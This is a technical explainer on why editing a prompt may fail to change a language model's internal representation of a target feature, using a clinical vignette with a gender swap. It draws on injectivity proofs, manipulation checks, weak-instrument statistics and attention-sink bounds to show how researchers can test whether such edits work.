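# Why edits to an input may fail to change a language model's internal activations, and how to test whether they do

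## What an input edit is supposed to change inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Inside, it consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers often study it by changing one thing in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, in *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them.

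In experiments of this kind, the researcher edits words and sees only the model's answer, but the claim being tested usually concerns something the model represents internally between the two, here the patient's gender. Whether the edit changed that representation is a separate question from whether it changed the answer.

### From text to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a position, numbered 1 to T, and at each position the model keeps a long vector of numbers. The vector starts as a learned code for the token (in many designs with a code for its place in the sequence), and several dozen layers then revise it in turn. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms what the position already holds. Both add their result to the running vector,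 which researchers call the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in a form that, for layer ℓ and position t, comes to

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t),

where h is the residual stream, a the addition from attention and m the addition from the MLP. After the final layer L, a fixed matrix turns h(L, T), the vector at the last position, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors that the model computes along the way are its activations.

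Attention obeys a restriction, the causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The MLP, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes in its summary of the architecture, works on the current position only. For anyone who edits a prompt this has two consequences. All activations before the edited word stay as they were, apart from the small differences that even repeated runs of the same prompt can show (the noise floor). And an edit in the middle of a prompt can affect the last position only through attention. To see why, write Δ for the value in the edited prompt minus the value in the original, and assume that the edit leaves the number of tokens alone. The last token is the same in both prompts, so Δh(0, T) = 0, and therefore

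Δh(L, T) = Σ [Δa(ℓ, T) + Δm(ℓ, T)], summed over all layers ℓ.

The MLP at the last position, T, produces the same output as before the edit until attention brings in information from the edited word, either directly or through positions in between. The whole difference at T therefore consists of that information and the results of later computation on it at T.

### One word in a vignette

Consider a short clinical vignette:

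> A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department with two hours of chest pressure. He says that it began while he was carrying shopping upstairs. His father had a heart attack at 61, and he takes tablets for high blood pressure. The most likely diagnosis is

An input edit changes the text before the model runs. This one replaces "man" with "woman" and leaves everything else the same, including the pronouns "He", "he", "His" and "he". The edited prompt therefore contains one cue for a woman and four for a man.

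The researcher wants to change the model's representation of the patient's gender (the target feature) and measures it at the last prompt token, "is", in a chosen layer. This token and layer together are the read-out position. One way to measure the change is to use other vignettes to estimate the direction in which activations for male and female patients differ (the target direction), then see how far the edit moves the vector at "is" along it.

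The last token is worth examining because the model computes the next word from there. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that this position can also carry a gender signal that the model uses. They gave OLMo-7B-Instruct hospital notes with gender words removed and used activation patching to insert activations from "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female" at the last prompt token. The output then mostly described a patient of that gender. This result comes from one model, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary change of wording would put the same signal in the same place.

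A one-word edit to this vignette leaves most of the evidence about the patient's gender in place, because that evidence is in the rest of the text. Such edits look attractive because they change only one word.

### The chain behind a prompt experiment

A researcher who compares the diagnoses from the two versions assumes that the edit changes the tokens, that the tokens change the representation of the target feature, and that this representation changes the output. The researcher controls the edit and observes the output, but does not observe the representation.

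Even a large, repeatable effect on a model's output does not show what the edit changed inside the model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, small models favour the repeated name, "John". When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with another name, the score of the correct name rose relative to that of "John" in all nine training runs, by 1.076 units on average. They describe the edit as a test of sensitivity to the repetition that does not identify where or how the model uses the information.

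### If the output stays the same

If the model gives the same diagnosis for "man" and "woman", gender may still play a part in its diagnosis. At least four different things could have happened.

The edit may not have changed the representation it was meant to change. The vector at the edited word certainly changed, since it starts from a different embedding. But the gender signal at "is" may hardly have changed, for instance because the pronouns already supply it. In that case, the experiment has not tested the effect of gender.

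An edit may also change a representation that the model then does not use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six open-weight models, before and after assistant training, with the results of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. In every model, the probes detected whether a statement was true with accuracy at or near the maximum, even when the statement included a negation, but the answers of several models without assistant training did not reflect this information. A model can therefore hold information at the position from which it answers and still not use it in the answer.

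It is harder to show that a particular representation has no use. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on an agent's last reasoning tokens predicted how concentrated its choice among actions would be (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline using only the length). But pushing the activations in a targeted direction produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, no more than with a random direction. The paper warns against inferring that the representation is causally irrelevant, because the interventions covered only some layers and directions, and there was no positive control (an intervention already known to work) to show that the method could detect an effect.

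A third possibility is that later layers compensated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) located one or two neurons in each of four models that carry about half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They moved the activation of these neurons in steps from its normal value (λ = +1) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1) and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line, own + γλ, where "own" is a constant for the unit and γ is a fixed slope. γ was reliably negative for 52 of the 81 later units, which means they counteracted the upstream signal in the normal state and counteracted it less when it weakened. The line holds within the range of activations that natural prompts produce, so a prompt edit that shifts such a signal should meet the same opposition. This is an inference, since the experiment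 changed neuron activations directly and did not edit prompts.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that later layers partly repaired disturbances in narrow parts of the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective*, by contrast, describes the stream as preserving information from layer to layer.

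The compensation is partial in all this work. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped their neurons fully to the opposite value, the model's total true-or-false effect still fell by 53 to 57%, even with compensation included. Compensation alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for an output that does not change at all, though it is more plausible for an effect that was small to begin with.

Coarse output measures also miss small effects. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the model's categorical answer changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't change. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender words to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, a clear and consistent shift. But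 the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 units, so the shift rarely changed the answer, and the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a harmless rewording.

Measuring activations can help separate these cases, but the result depends on which layer is measured. If an edit changes the gender signal at "is" in layer 15 and later layers cancel that change by layer 30, a researcher who looks only at layer 30 will think the edit never affected the signal.

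### If the output changes

A changed diagnosis is not proof either. Yang and colleagues repeated their test on the 919 exam questions, but paraphrased one sentence instead of swapping the gender. The paraphrase changed the model's answer on 14.1% of the questions and the gender swap on 14.9%, which are statistically indistinguishable rates. A paraphrase used this way is a null edit, which is comparable to the edit being tested but should leave the target feature unchanged.

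Their explanation of the problem comes from causal inference. A researcher can change gender in a text only by changing words, which also changes the words' frequency, their grammar, and their fit with the rest of the passage. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, and the output alone cannot show which part of the edit affected it. In the vignette above, "A 58-year-old woman … He says" looks like a typing error, or like a text about two people. If the diagnosis changes, the cause may be the clash between noun and pronoun, and the model's representation of the patient's gender may not have changed.

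*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that an intervention inside the model can also change an answer without changing the fact representation under study. It therefore measures the two outcomes separately.

### Checking the manipulation

Psychologists have long had this problem. They cannot set people's anxiety to a chosen value to test whether it makes them seek company. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) recounts studies by Schachter in which a stern experimenter in a lab coat told participants to expect electric shocks. This raised anxiety in the first experiment but not significantly in some of the later ones. Schachter had also asked participants to rate their anxiety. When he regrouped them by these ratings, he found a relation between anxiety and wanting company that had not been significant between the groups he had assigned. This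 relation was only a correlation, because he had not assigned the ratings.

Such a rating is a manipulation check, a measurement that shows whether an intervention changed its intended target. It is mainly useful for interpreting null results. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, notes that a study may find nothing because the mental process has no effect on the outcome or because the manipulation failed to change the process. Of the 109 effect sizes it covers, 51 came from studies that reported no check.

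A check can also measure the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* notes that when participants recall an event in which they lacked control, the check may measure how much control they had in that event rather than how much control they feel they have now. Similarly, a probe of a language model's activations at "is" might detect that the word "woman" occurred somewhere in the prompt rather than that the patient is a woman.

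Hauser and colleagues are critical of manipulation checks because asking a human participant the question can strengthen or undo the treatment. Recording a model's activations doesn't affect its computation, but asking the model a question changes the prompt. Yang and colleagues swapped all gender words in their vignettes and asked "Is this patient male?", and the answers of two Llama models flipped in 87% and 96% of cases, so the information was clearly available to the models. But if the question comes after the vignette, the causal mask guarantees only that the activations within the vignette are the same as in the diagnosis prompt. Activations at the last position can differ, and the model may move information about the patient's gender there because the question asks about it.

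The measured success rate also depends on how strict the check is. Ahsan and colleagues asked the model to state the patient's gender and found that it named the gender they had inserted 96% of the time for female and 94% for male. Success was 100% under a looser rule that required only that the output not mention the other gender, so an output that mentioned no gender would also pass.

### How much change is enough

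Economists have worked out what happens when a manipulation succeeds only slightly. Suppose that a lottery offers some workers a place on a training course, and a researcher uses the lottery to estimate what the course does to earnings. The lottery is an instrument: it changes who takes the treatment. If hardly anyone takes up the offer, winners and losers will earn about the same, whatever the course is worth. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, call an instrument weak when its correlation with the treatment is close to zero. Their basic relation is

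δ = πβ,

where π is the effect of the instrument on the treatment (the first stage), β the effect of the treatment on the outcome, and δ the effect of the instrument on the outcome. For a prompt experiment, π is the effect of the edit on the representation, β the effect of the representation on the output, and δ what the researcher sees. With one instrument and one treatment the estimate of β is the ratio δ/π, and if π is zero the data contain no information about β.

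Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that the edit changes the log-odds of a diagnosis by 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.04 either way. If it moved the gender representation by 80% of the usual distance between male and female patients, the effect of the full distance lies between about −0.04 and 0.06, and gender really does matter little here. If it moved the representation by 2%, the same output result allows anything from −1.5 to 2.5. (Both ranges treat π as known exactly; uncertainty about it would widen them.)

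So a first stage that merely differs from zero is not enough. Economists judge it by an F-statistic, which compares the estimated π with its sampling error, and a common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should exceed 10. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) cites later work in which Lee and colleagues raise that threshold to 104.7 so that the usual significance tests have correct error rates. These thresholds apply to a particular regression method, not to activations. According to Andrews and colleagues, resampling the data with the bootstrap does not solve the problem of a weak first stage either. The estimate of π is almost never exactly zero, so the bootstrap treats β as measurable even when it is not.

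An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the treatment. The lottery would fail this condition if winning cheered people up and so made them work harder. The clash between "woman" and "He" is the same kind of failure. A manipulation check measures π, but it cannot rule out that the edit affected the diagnosis by another route. The researcher needs null edits to test for that.

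## Theory: when two different prompts can produce the same activations

The effect of an edit on the target representation, π in the notation above, can be exactly zero. The usual reasons are ordinary, and a researcher can rule them out in minutes. Outside these cases, an edit has been proven to nearly always change the activations at the last token, but the proof doesn't show how large the change is.

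### Edits that never reach the read-out position

An edit can have zero measured effect because of the causal mask, which leaves all activations before the edit unchanged. For example, if a researcher adds "The patient is a woman" after the vignette, the average activation over the vignette's tokens will not change. The researcher can check for this problem by printing the token IDs of both prompts (the numbers the tokenizer assigns to tokens), finding the first position where they differ, and making sure that the read-out position is there or later.

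Other edits disappear before the model runs. Some tokenizers normalise text first, for example by converting capitals to lower case or replacing unusual variants of a character with the standard one. A chat template, which wraps a user's message in the markers that a chat model expects, may trim spaces and line breaks at either end of the message. Software that enforces a maximum length cuts off any text beyond it. If a hospital note mentions the patient's gender only at token 1,100 and the limit is 1,024, changing the gender doesn't change the model's input. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, truncated a large set of texts and then removed duplicates by comparing tokens rather than text, so that two texts which had become the same prompt would not count as a collision. Researchers can again check for this by comparing token IDs, but only after normalisation,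 templating and truncation, since identical IDs at that point mean the model received the same prompt twice.

Stored results can have the same effect. To avoid repeating computation, inference software keeps some of attention's intermediate results in a key-value cache and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. If the software matches the wrong prompt, or if a script loads activations saved from an earlier run, the researcher again compares the original with itself, and the activations are identical even though the token IDs differ. Switching off the cache, deleting saved files and recomputing both prompts will show whether this happened. A quicker test is to run an unrelated prompt. If it also gives the same vector, that vector is left over from an earlier run.

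### The injectivity theorem

Suppose that the two token sequences really do differ and that the researcher measures at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that an exact tie is then almost impossible. Their result is about decoder-only transformers, the kind of model described above. Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters and r(s; θ) for the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt s. If the parameters start from random values and training takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps, then with probability one

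s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A map with this property is injective. "With probability one" refers to the random starting parameters, not to the choice of prompts.

This can be true even though parts of the model discard information. Attention, for example, takes averages, and many sets of numbers have the same average. But the prompts up to a given length form a finite set, and a map that merges some points of a continuous space can still keep a finite set of points distinct.

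The proof starts from real-analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, but the activation function ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero. Nearly all the components of a modern language model are real-analytic: matrix products, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the normalisation of vectors (given a small positive constant in the denominator), and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so for a given prompt the map from θ to r(s; θ) is too. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use real-analytic activation functions.

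Now take two different prompts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The two prompts produce the same vector exactly when h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a randomly chosen θ is almost surely outside such a set. Finding one θ for which the prompts give different vectors therefore shows that they give different vectors for almost every θ.

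If the prompts end in different tokens, it is enough to let every layer add nothing and give the two tokens different embeddings. The two vignettes are harder because both end in "is" and differ only at "man" and "woman". For them, the proof uses a single attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to the changed word and copy a component that only one of the two embeddings has. Trained models need not resemble this construction, but it shows that h is not zero everywhere, so the pair's collision set has measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, all their collision sets together also have measure zero.

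Training that starts from randomly chosen parameters also has zero probability of producing a collision. A gradient step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size, here between 0 and 1. To cause collisions with positive probability, a step would have to map a region of positive volume into the collision set, which has zero volume. It could do so only where its Jacobian determinant (the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes) is zero. This determinant is also a real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the probability of a collision stays zero however many steps training takes. The argument also works for training on small batches of data.

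von Strauss extends the result to intermediate layers and to other smooth optimisers such as Adam. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides under every possible θ, or almost no θ produces any collision. The extension leaves out weight or gradient clipping and updates in low precision, both of which are common in the training of large models. The theorem is therefore about an idealised version of training, and whether real models have collisions is partly an empirical matter.

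### Exceptions to the theorem

A researcher can make two different prompts produce the same activations by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Swapping one token for the other then changes none of the model's activations. This could also happen by accident if a researcher adds two new tokens to a vocabulary and starts both at the average of the existing embeddings. The two tokens remain interchangeable as inputs until training separates their embeddings. Comparing their rows in the embedding matrix is enough to check.

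Another exception depends on how the model encodes position. For prompts of different lengths, the proof relies on a separate learned vector for each position, which GPT-2 has. Llama and Qwen models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which affect how much attention each position receives but add nothing to the vectors themselves. If a prompt consists of one token repeated, every position therefore starts from the same vector. Attention averages these identical vectors, so its result is the same whatever the attention weights, and the MLP then computes the same output at every position. Prompts with three and four copies of the token therefore produce the same state at the last position for every θ. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that repeated tokens have identical states under RoPE, under ALiBi (which reduces attention with distance) and in models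 without any position encoding.

Measurements agree with this. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the representations of repeated tokens become indistinguishable in Qwen3-4B, which uses RoPE, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that RoPE makes it hard for a model to distinguish the first token from later copies of it. In GPT2-XL, however, the first token keeps a large share of the attention even when all tokens are the same. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that swapping the first position's learned vector with a later position's moved the attention to that later position.

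In practice, a start-of-text token usually breaks the symmetry. The exception also matters little for swapping one word. If attention weights all T positions equally, changing one token changes the average at the last position by 1/T of the difference between the two tokens' contributions, which is small but not zero. So a suitable θ exists even without position encoding, and the argument applies to "man" and "woman" in a RoPE model with randomly chosen parameters.

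Rounding can also make different prompts produce the same activations. In exact arithmetic, a start token followed by 1,000 copies of some token gives a slightly different final state from one followed by 1,001, because the start token's share of the attention is different. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with finite precision this difference disappears after enough copies, and the scores for the next token become identical. This is stricter than representational collapse, in which states only become very close. Softmax adds up one number per position, and once the running total is large, rounding may leave it unchanged when another number is added. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 gives 256.

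The proof assumes that the computer adds strictly from left to right. It covers models without position encoding and one implementation of ALiBi, but not RoPE. It guarantees identical activations only after a token has been repeated many times. Without position encoding, the bound is 2^p copies per layer at p bits of precision, or about 2.1 million copies for 32 layers at 16 bits, although in practice the running totals may stop changing much earlier. This does not affect ordinary edits to a vignette, but lengthening an already long run of one token is a poor test because it may leave the activations unchanged.

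### Searches for collisions in real models

Two states that differ only in the tenth decimal place satisfy the theorem, so distances have to come from measurement. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus called The Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They found no collisions in any model. Their plots mark the collision threshold at a Euclidean distance of 10⁻⁶, and the formal criterion requires every coordinate of the two vectors to agree within a small numerical tolerance. Their table of minimum distances by layer has these values for four models:

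| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest value is a thousand times the threshold. The exact numbers are uncertain, but this doesn't change the conclusion. A second table in the same paper, which compares quantised and unquantised models, puts the last-layer minimum of unquantised Llama-3.1-8B at 1.274 rather than 0.620, and those of Mistral and Phi at 1.136 and 8.780. One of the closest Llama pairs printed in the paper is also 1.274 apart, which fits the second table.

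The closest pairs were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically with a few blank lines added at the end of one. This is what one would hope for, since such edits hardly change the meaning. But most of the 5 billion pairs are unrelated texts, so the search provides little evidence about the typical effect of changing one word.

The second test does change single tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They give the total as more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collision. That number is ten times the roughly 34 billion pairs in Gemma's vocabulary, so the compared prompts share their opening and differ only in the last token. (For GPT-2, with its 50,257 tokens, the same calculation gives about 13 billion.)

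Prompts that differ only in the last token are the easy case, because the new token enters the residual stream directly at the position where the researcher measures. The exhaustive test doesn't cover edits in the middle of a prompt, such as changing "man" to "woman", which can affect that position only through attention.

Another of their experiments comes closer. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same words, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Every prompt ends in the same token and leads the model to predict "dog", so any difference at the last position must have arrived through attention. The minimum distances in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.046, 0.733 and 6.227 at the first, middle and last layer. The model carries information about the earlier text to the last position even when its prediction doesn't depend on that information.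 However, these prompts differ by a whole passage, and changing a single word might have a much smaller effect.

### How far apart the states are

Whether 0.620 is a large distance depends on how long the vectors are. von Strauss measured two quantities that help with this. The separation margin of a layer is the smallest distance between the last-token states of any two different prompts in a set,

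m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖,

where F(s) is the state that the layer computes for prompt s. Half the margin is the error that the states can tolerate: if noise or rounding moves each of them by less than m/2, no two can meet. The experiments used film reviews and web text with Llama-3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion. Instead of the strict minimum, which depends on a single pair, they report the first percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. No two prompts had identical states in any layer.

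The margins grew with depth, but so did the average length of the vectors, often sharply in the last layers. After division by that length, the margins were roughly the same at all depths, so the increase from 0.001 to 0.620 in the table above is probably mostly a change of scale. Raw distances from different layers or models are not comparable, and a researcher should divide them by the typical length of the vectors before concluding that an edit's effect grows from layer to layer. Training doesn't seem to push prompts together either. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, the normalised margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout training.

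The second quantity is the co-Lipschitz constant, the least movement per changed token:

α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / d(s, s′),

where d(s, s′) is the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length have different tokens. This looks like exactly what someone planning an edit would want. If α were 0.05, changing any one token would move the state by at least 0.05.

The published estimates do not support that reading. They are again first percentiles, computed from 50,000 random pairs of prompts per layer, and two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position. Suppose such a pair differs at 500 positions and its states are 50 apart. The ratio is 50 / 500 = 0.1, but this averages over 500 simultaneous changes, and changing only one of those tokens could move the state much less or much more.

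The same problem affects the finding that α shrinks with longer contexts. Von Strauss varied the length from 16 to 512 tokens and interprets the decline as a sign that models compress differences more in long prompts. The way the ratio is defined could also produce the decline. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma, Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances between prompts rise at short lengths and then level off. If the distance stays constant while the number of differing positions grows, the ratio falls even if each token matters as much as before. Testing whether one edit has less effect in a long prompt requires pairs of prompts that differ in one token.

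### Rounding the weights and rounding the activations

The two papers appear to disagree about quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Von Strauss found 1,713 colliding pairs of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit quantisation, while Nikolaou and colleagues found none in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, also at 4 bits. The results differ because the two studies rounded different things.

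von Strauss ran the model as usual, saved the activations and rounded them afterwards. Each coordinate moved to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid with step

δ = 2R / (2^b − 1),

where b is the number of bits and R the largest absolute value of any coordinate in that layer. At 4 bits, every coordinate smaller than R/15 becomes zero. If a single coordinate reaches 300 and most of the others are below 20, to take invented numbers, the rounding erases most of the vector, and prompts that differed only in the small coordinates now share a state. Most of the collisions were in the deeper layers. At 8 bits the grid is 17 times finer, and there were none.

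Rounding with step size δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector of d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. No two states can merge if this distance is less than half the margin m, that is, if δ < m/√d. In this model d is 4,096, so the bound is m/64. Von Strauss finds that the condition fails in the layers where the collisions appear, though the check uses first-percentile margins, which are larger than the true minimum. Basing the grid on the largest value is also crude, as the paper acknowledges, and a more careful scheme would probably cause fewer collisions.

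Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the model's weights before running it. Rounded weights are another value of θ. The model still computes its activations on a much finer scale, and no later step rounds neighbouring states to the same value. For Llama, the minimum distance between last-layer states was 2.281 with 4-bit weights and 6.597 with 8-bit weights, against 1.274 without quantisation. The paper describes this as more than doubling the distance, which is true of 8-bit weights in all three models compared but of 4-bit weights only in Phi-4-mini. The increase may also reflect longer vectors rather than better separation. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because the possible values of rounded weights form a set of measure zero and could in principle lie inside the collision set.

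Ordinary computation also rounds activations, but more finely. Von Strauss's "full precision" is bf16, which stores a state of 4,096 coordinates in 65,536 bits. Specifying a token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must produce the same state. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, and neither search found a collision in unquantised models.

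### What a nonzero difference is worth

Changing "man" to "woman" will thus almost certainly change the vector at "is", but so will changing "shopping" to "groceries" or adding a blank line. Measuring only the target direction doesn't avoid this. For a direction u chosen in advance, the movement along it, u · Δh, is also a real-analytic function of θ, so by the same argument it is almost never exactly zero. Harmless rewordings therefore also move the state along the gender direction, if only slightly.

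Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when a probe fails to find something in the activations, the information is still there. They support this with an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error. It works through the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the resulting state matches the observed one. A tiny difference between states is enough for this comparison. But the model's later layers do not search for exact matches, so a difference that identifies the prompt perfectly may still be far too small to affect the diagnosis.

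Editing a prompt therefore nearly always changes the activations at and after the edited position, so it is more useful to measure how far the edit moved them and how much of that movement was along the target direction.

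## Theory and measurement: how attention weakens a token change

In the vignette, about 50 tokens separate "man" from the read-out position at "is", and only attention can carry the effect of an edit from one to the other. The size of the effect at "is" therefore depends on how strongly later positions attend to the edited word. In many models, most attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which should make changes elsewhere in the prompt spread less.

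### Paths from the edited word to the read-out position

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, a position gives a weight to itself and to every earlier position, and these weights sum to 1. The head computes a value vector from the residual stream at each of those positions, multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results. If "is" gives "man" a weight of 0.1, and the weights stay the same after the edit, the head's output at "is" changes by a tenth of the change in the value vector at "man".

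The effect can also arrive indirectly. In one layer, attention may copy information from "man" to the first "He", where the residual stream carries it until "is" attends to "He" in a later layer. A path is the sequence of positions the information occupies after each layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) expresses the total effect of a small change as a sum over all such paths. The causal mask allows paths to run only forward. With 50 positions to cross and 32 layers, there are about 10²² paths, nearly all with a tiny weight.

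### The sensitivity bound

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive an upper bound on this sum. With h again for the residual stream, i for the edited position and T for the read-out position, their Theorem 3.2 is

‖∂h(L, T) / ∂h(0, i)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ ᾱ(L; T, k_{L−1}) · … · ᾱ(2; k₂, k₁) · ᾱ(1; k₁, i),

where the sum runs over all paths i → k₁ → … → k_{L−1} → T.

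The left side is the derivative of the final vector at T with respect to the starting vector at i. Its norm is the largest factor by which a very small change at i can grow or shrink on the way to T. L is the number of layers, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the positions that a path occupies after layers 1, 2 and so on. C is the greatest Lipschitz constant of any layer, a limit on how much the layer's weight matrices and MLP can enlarge a difference. Finally, ᾱ(ℓ; q, p) is the attention that position q gives to position p in layer ℓ, added up over all heads, plus 1 if q and p are the same position. The extra 1 stands for the residual connection, which passes on a position's own vector in full. (The theorem as printed adds 1/H, where H is the number of heads, but the proof counts this term once per head, which makes 1.)

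The proof uses the chain rule to split the derivative into one factor per layer, then shows that the factor for a step from p to q in layer ℓ is at most C · ᾱ(ℓ; q, p).

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) writes the sum as one entry in a product of matrices, so it can be computed without listing 10²² paths. A researcher can put each layer's ᾱ values into a T × T matrix, multiply the matrices in order, and read off row T, column i. For activations averaged over all positions, the bound uses the average of column i instead. That average includes the edited position, so a difference in averaged activations may come largely from the edited word's own vector and be poor evidence of what reached the rest of the prompt.

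### A worked example with an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention while contributing little content. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence marker that the software adds before the text. Because the attention weights in a head must sum to 1, the attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues found that in one head of Google's Gemma 7B, the marker had the shortest value vector of all tokens. A head that attends to such a token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

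Suppose a model has two layers, one head per layer and three tokens: a sink, the edited token and the read-out token. In both layers, the edited token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink and 0.2 to itself. The read-out token gives 0.8 to the sink, 0.1 to the edited token and 0.1 to itself. If we remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the edited token gives 1.0 to itself, and the read-out token gives 0.5 to the edited token and 0.5 to itself.

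The information has to move from the edited token to the read-out token in one of the two layers and stay where it is in the other:

| Path | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in layer 1, move in layer 2 | 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Move in layer 1, stay in layer 2 | 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Sum | 0.23 | 1.75 |

The path sum is 7.6 times smaller with the sink than without it. The sink comes before the edited token and cannot attend to it, so no path from the edited token runs through the sink. The sink's vector is therefore the same in both prompts, and attention to it carries no information about the edit.

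### What the bound leaves out

With the same weights in 32 layers instead of two, the sums would be about 321 and 4.3 billion, and neither is a sensible estimate of how far an edit moves a vector. The factor C^L makes the bound even larger because C is greater than 1, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that attention's weight matrices alone had norms above 1 in every layer. The bound also adds the sizes of all contributions, but in the model these are vectors that can partly cancel. The bound is useful for comparing attention patterns, but a large value does not show that an edit has a large effect.

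A small value is not a guarantee either. Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed when they take the derivative, which spares them from differentiating through the softmax. But a different word also changes how much attention the word attracts. To first order, the change in a head's output is

Δ(Σ α_p v_p) ≈ Σ α_p Δv_p + Σ Δα_p v_p,

where α_p is the weight on position p and v_p its value vector. The bound covers only the first sum, so the true sensitivity can exceed it.

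The Gemma head mentioned above, for example, attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence marker. Replacing the apostrophe with another token should shift the head's attention to the marker, and a path sum computed from the original attention weights would miss this shift.

Researchers disagree about how serious the omission is. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the analysis leaves out the part of attention that computes the weights. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same simplification and argues that the pattern of information flow would look the same without the simplification. According to *Chaos in reason*, the omitted term is zero only if a position puts all its attention on one token.

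In the three-token example, the sink weakens the missing term too. The edited token's weight α changes with its attention score at the rate α(1 − α), which is 0.09 with the sink and 0.25 without it. With different weights, a sink could make α more sensitive to the edit, for example by lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5.

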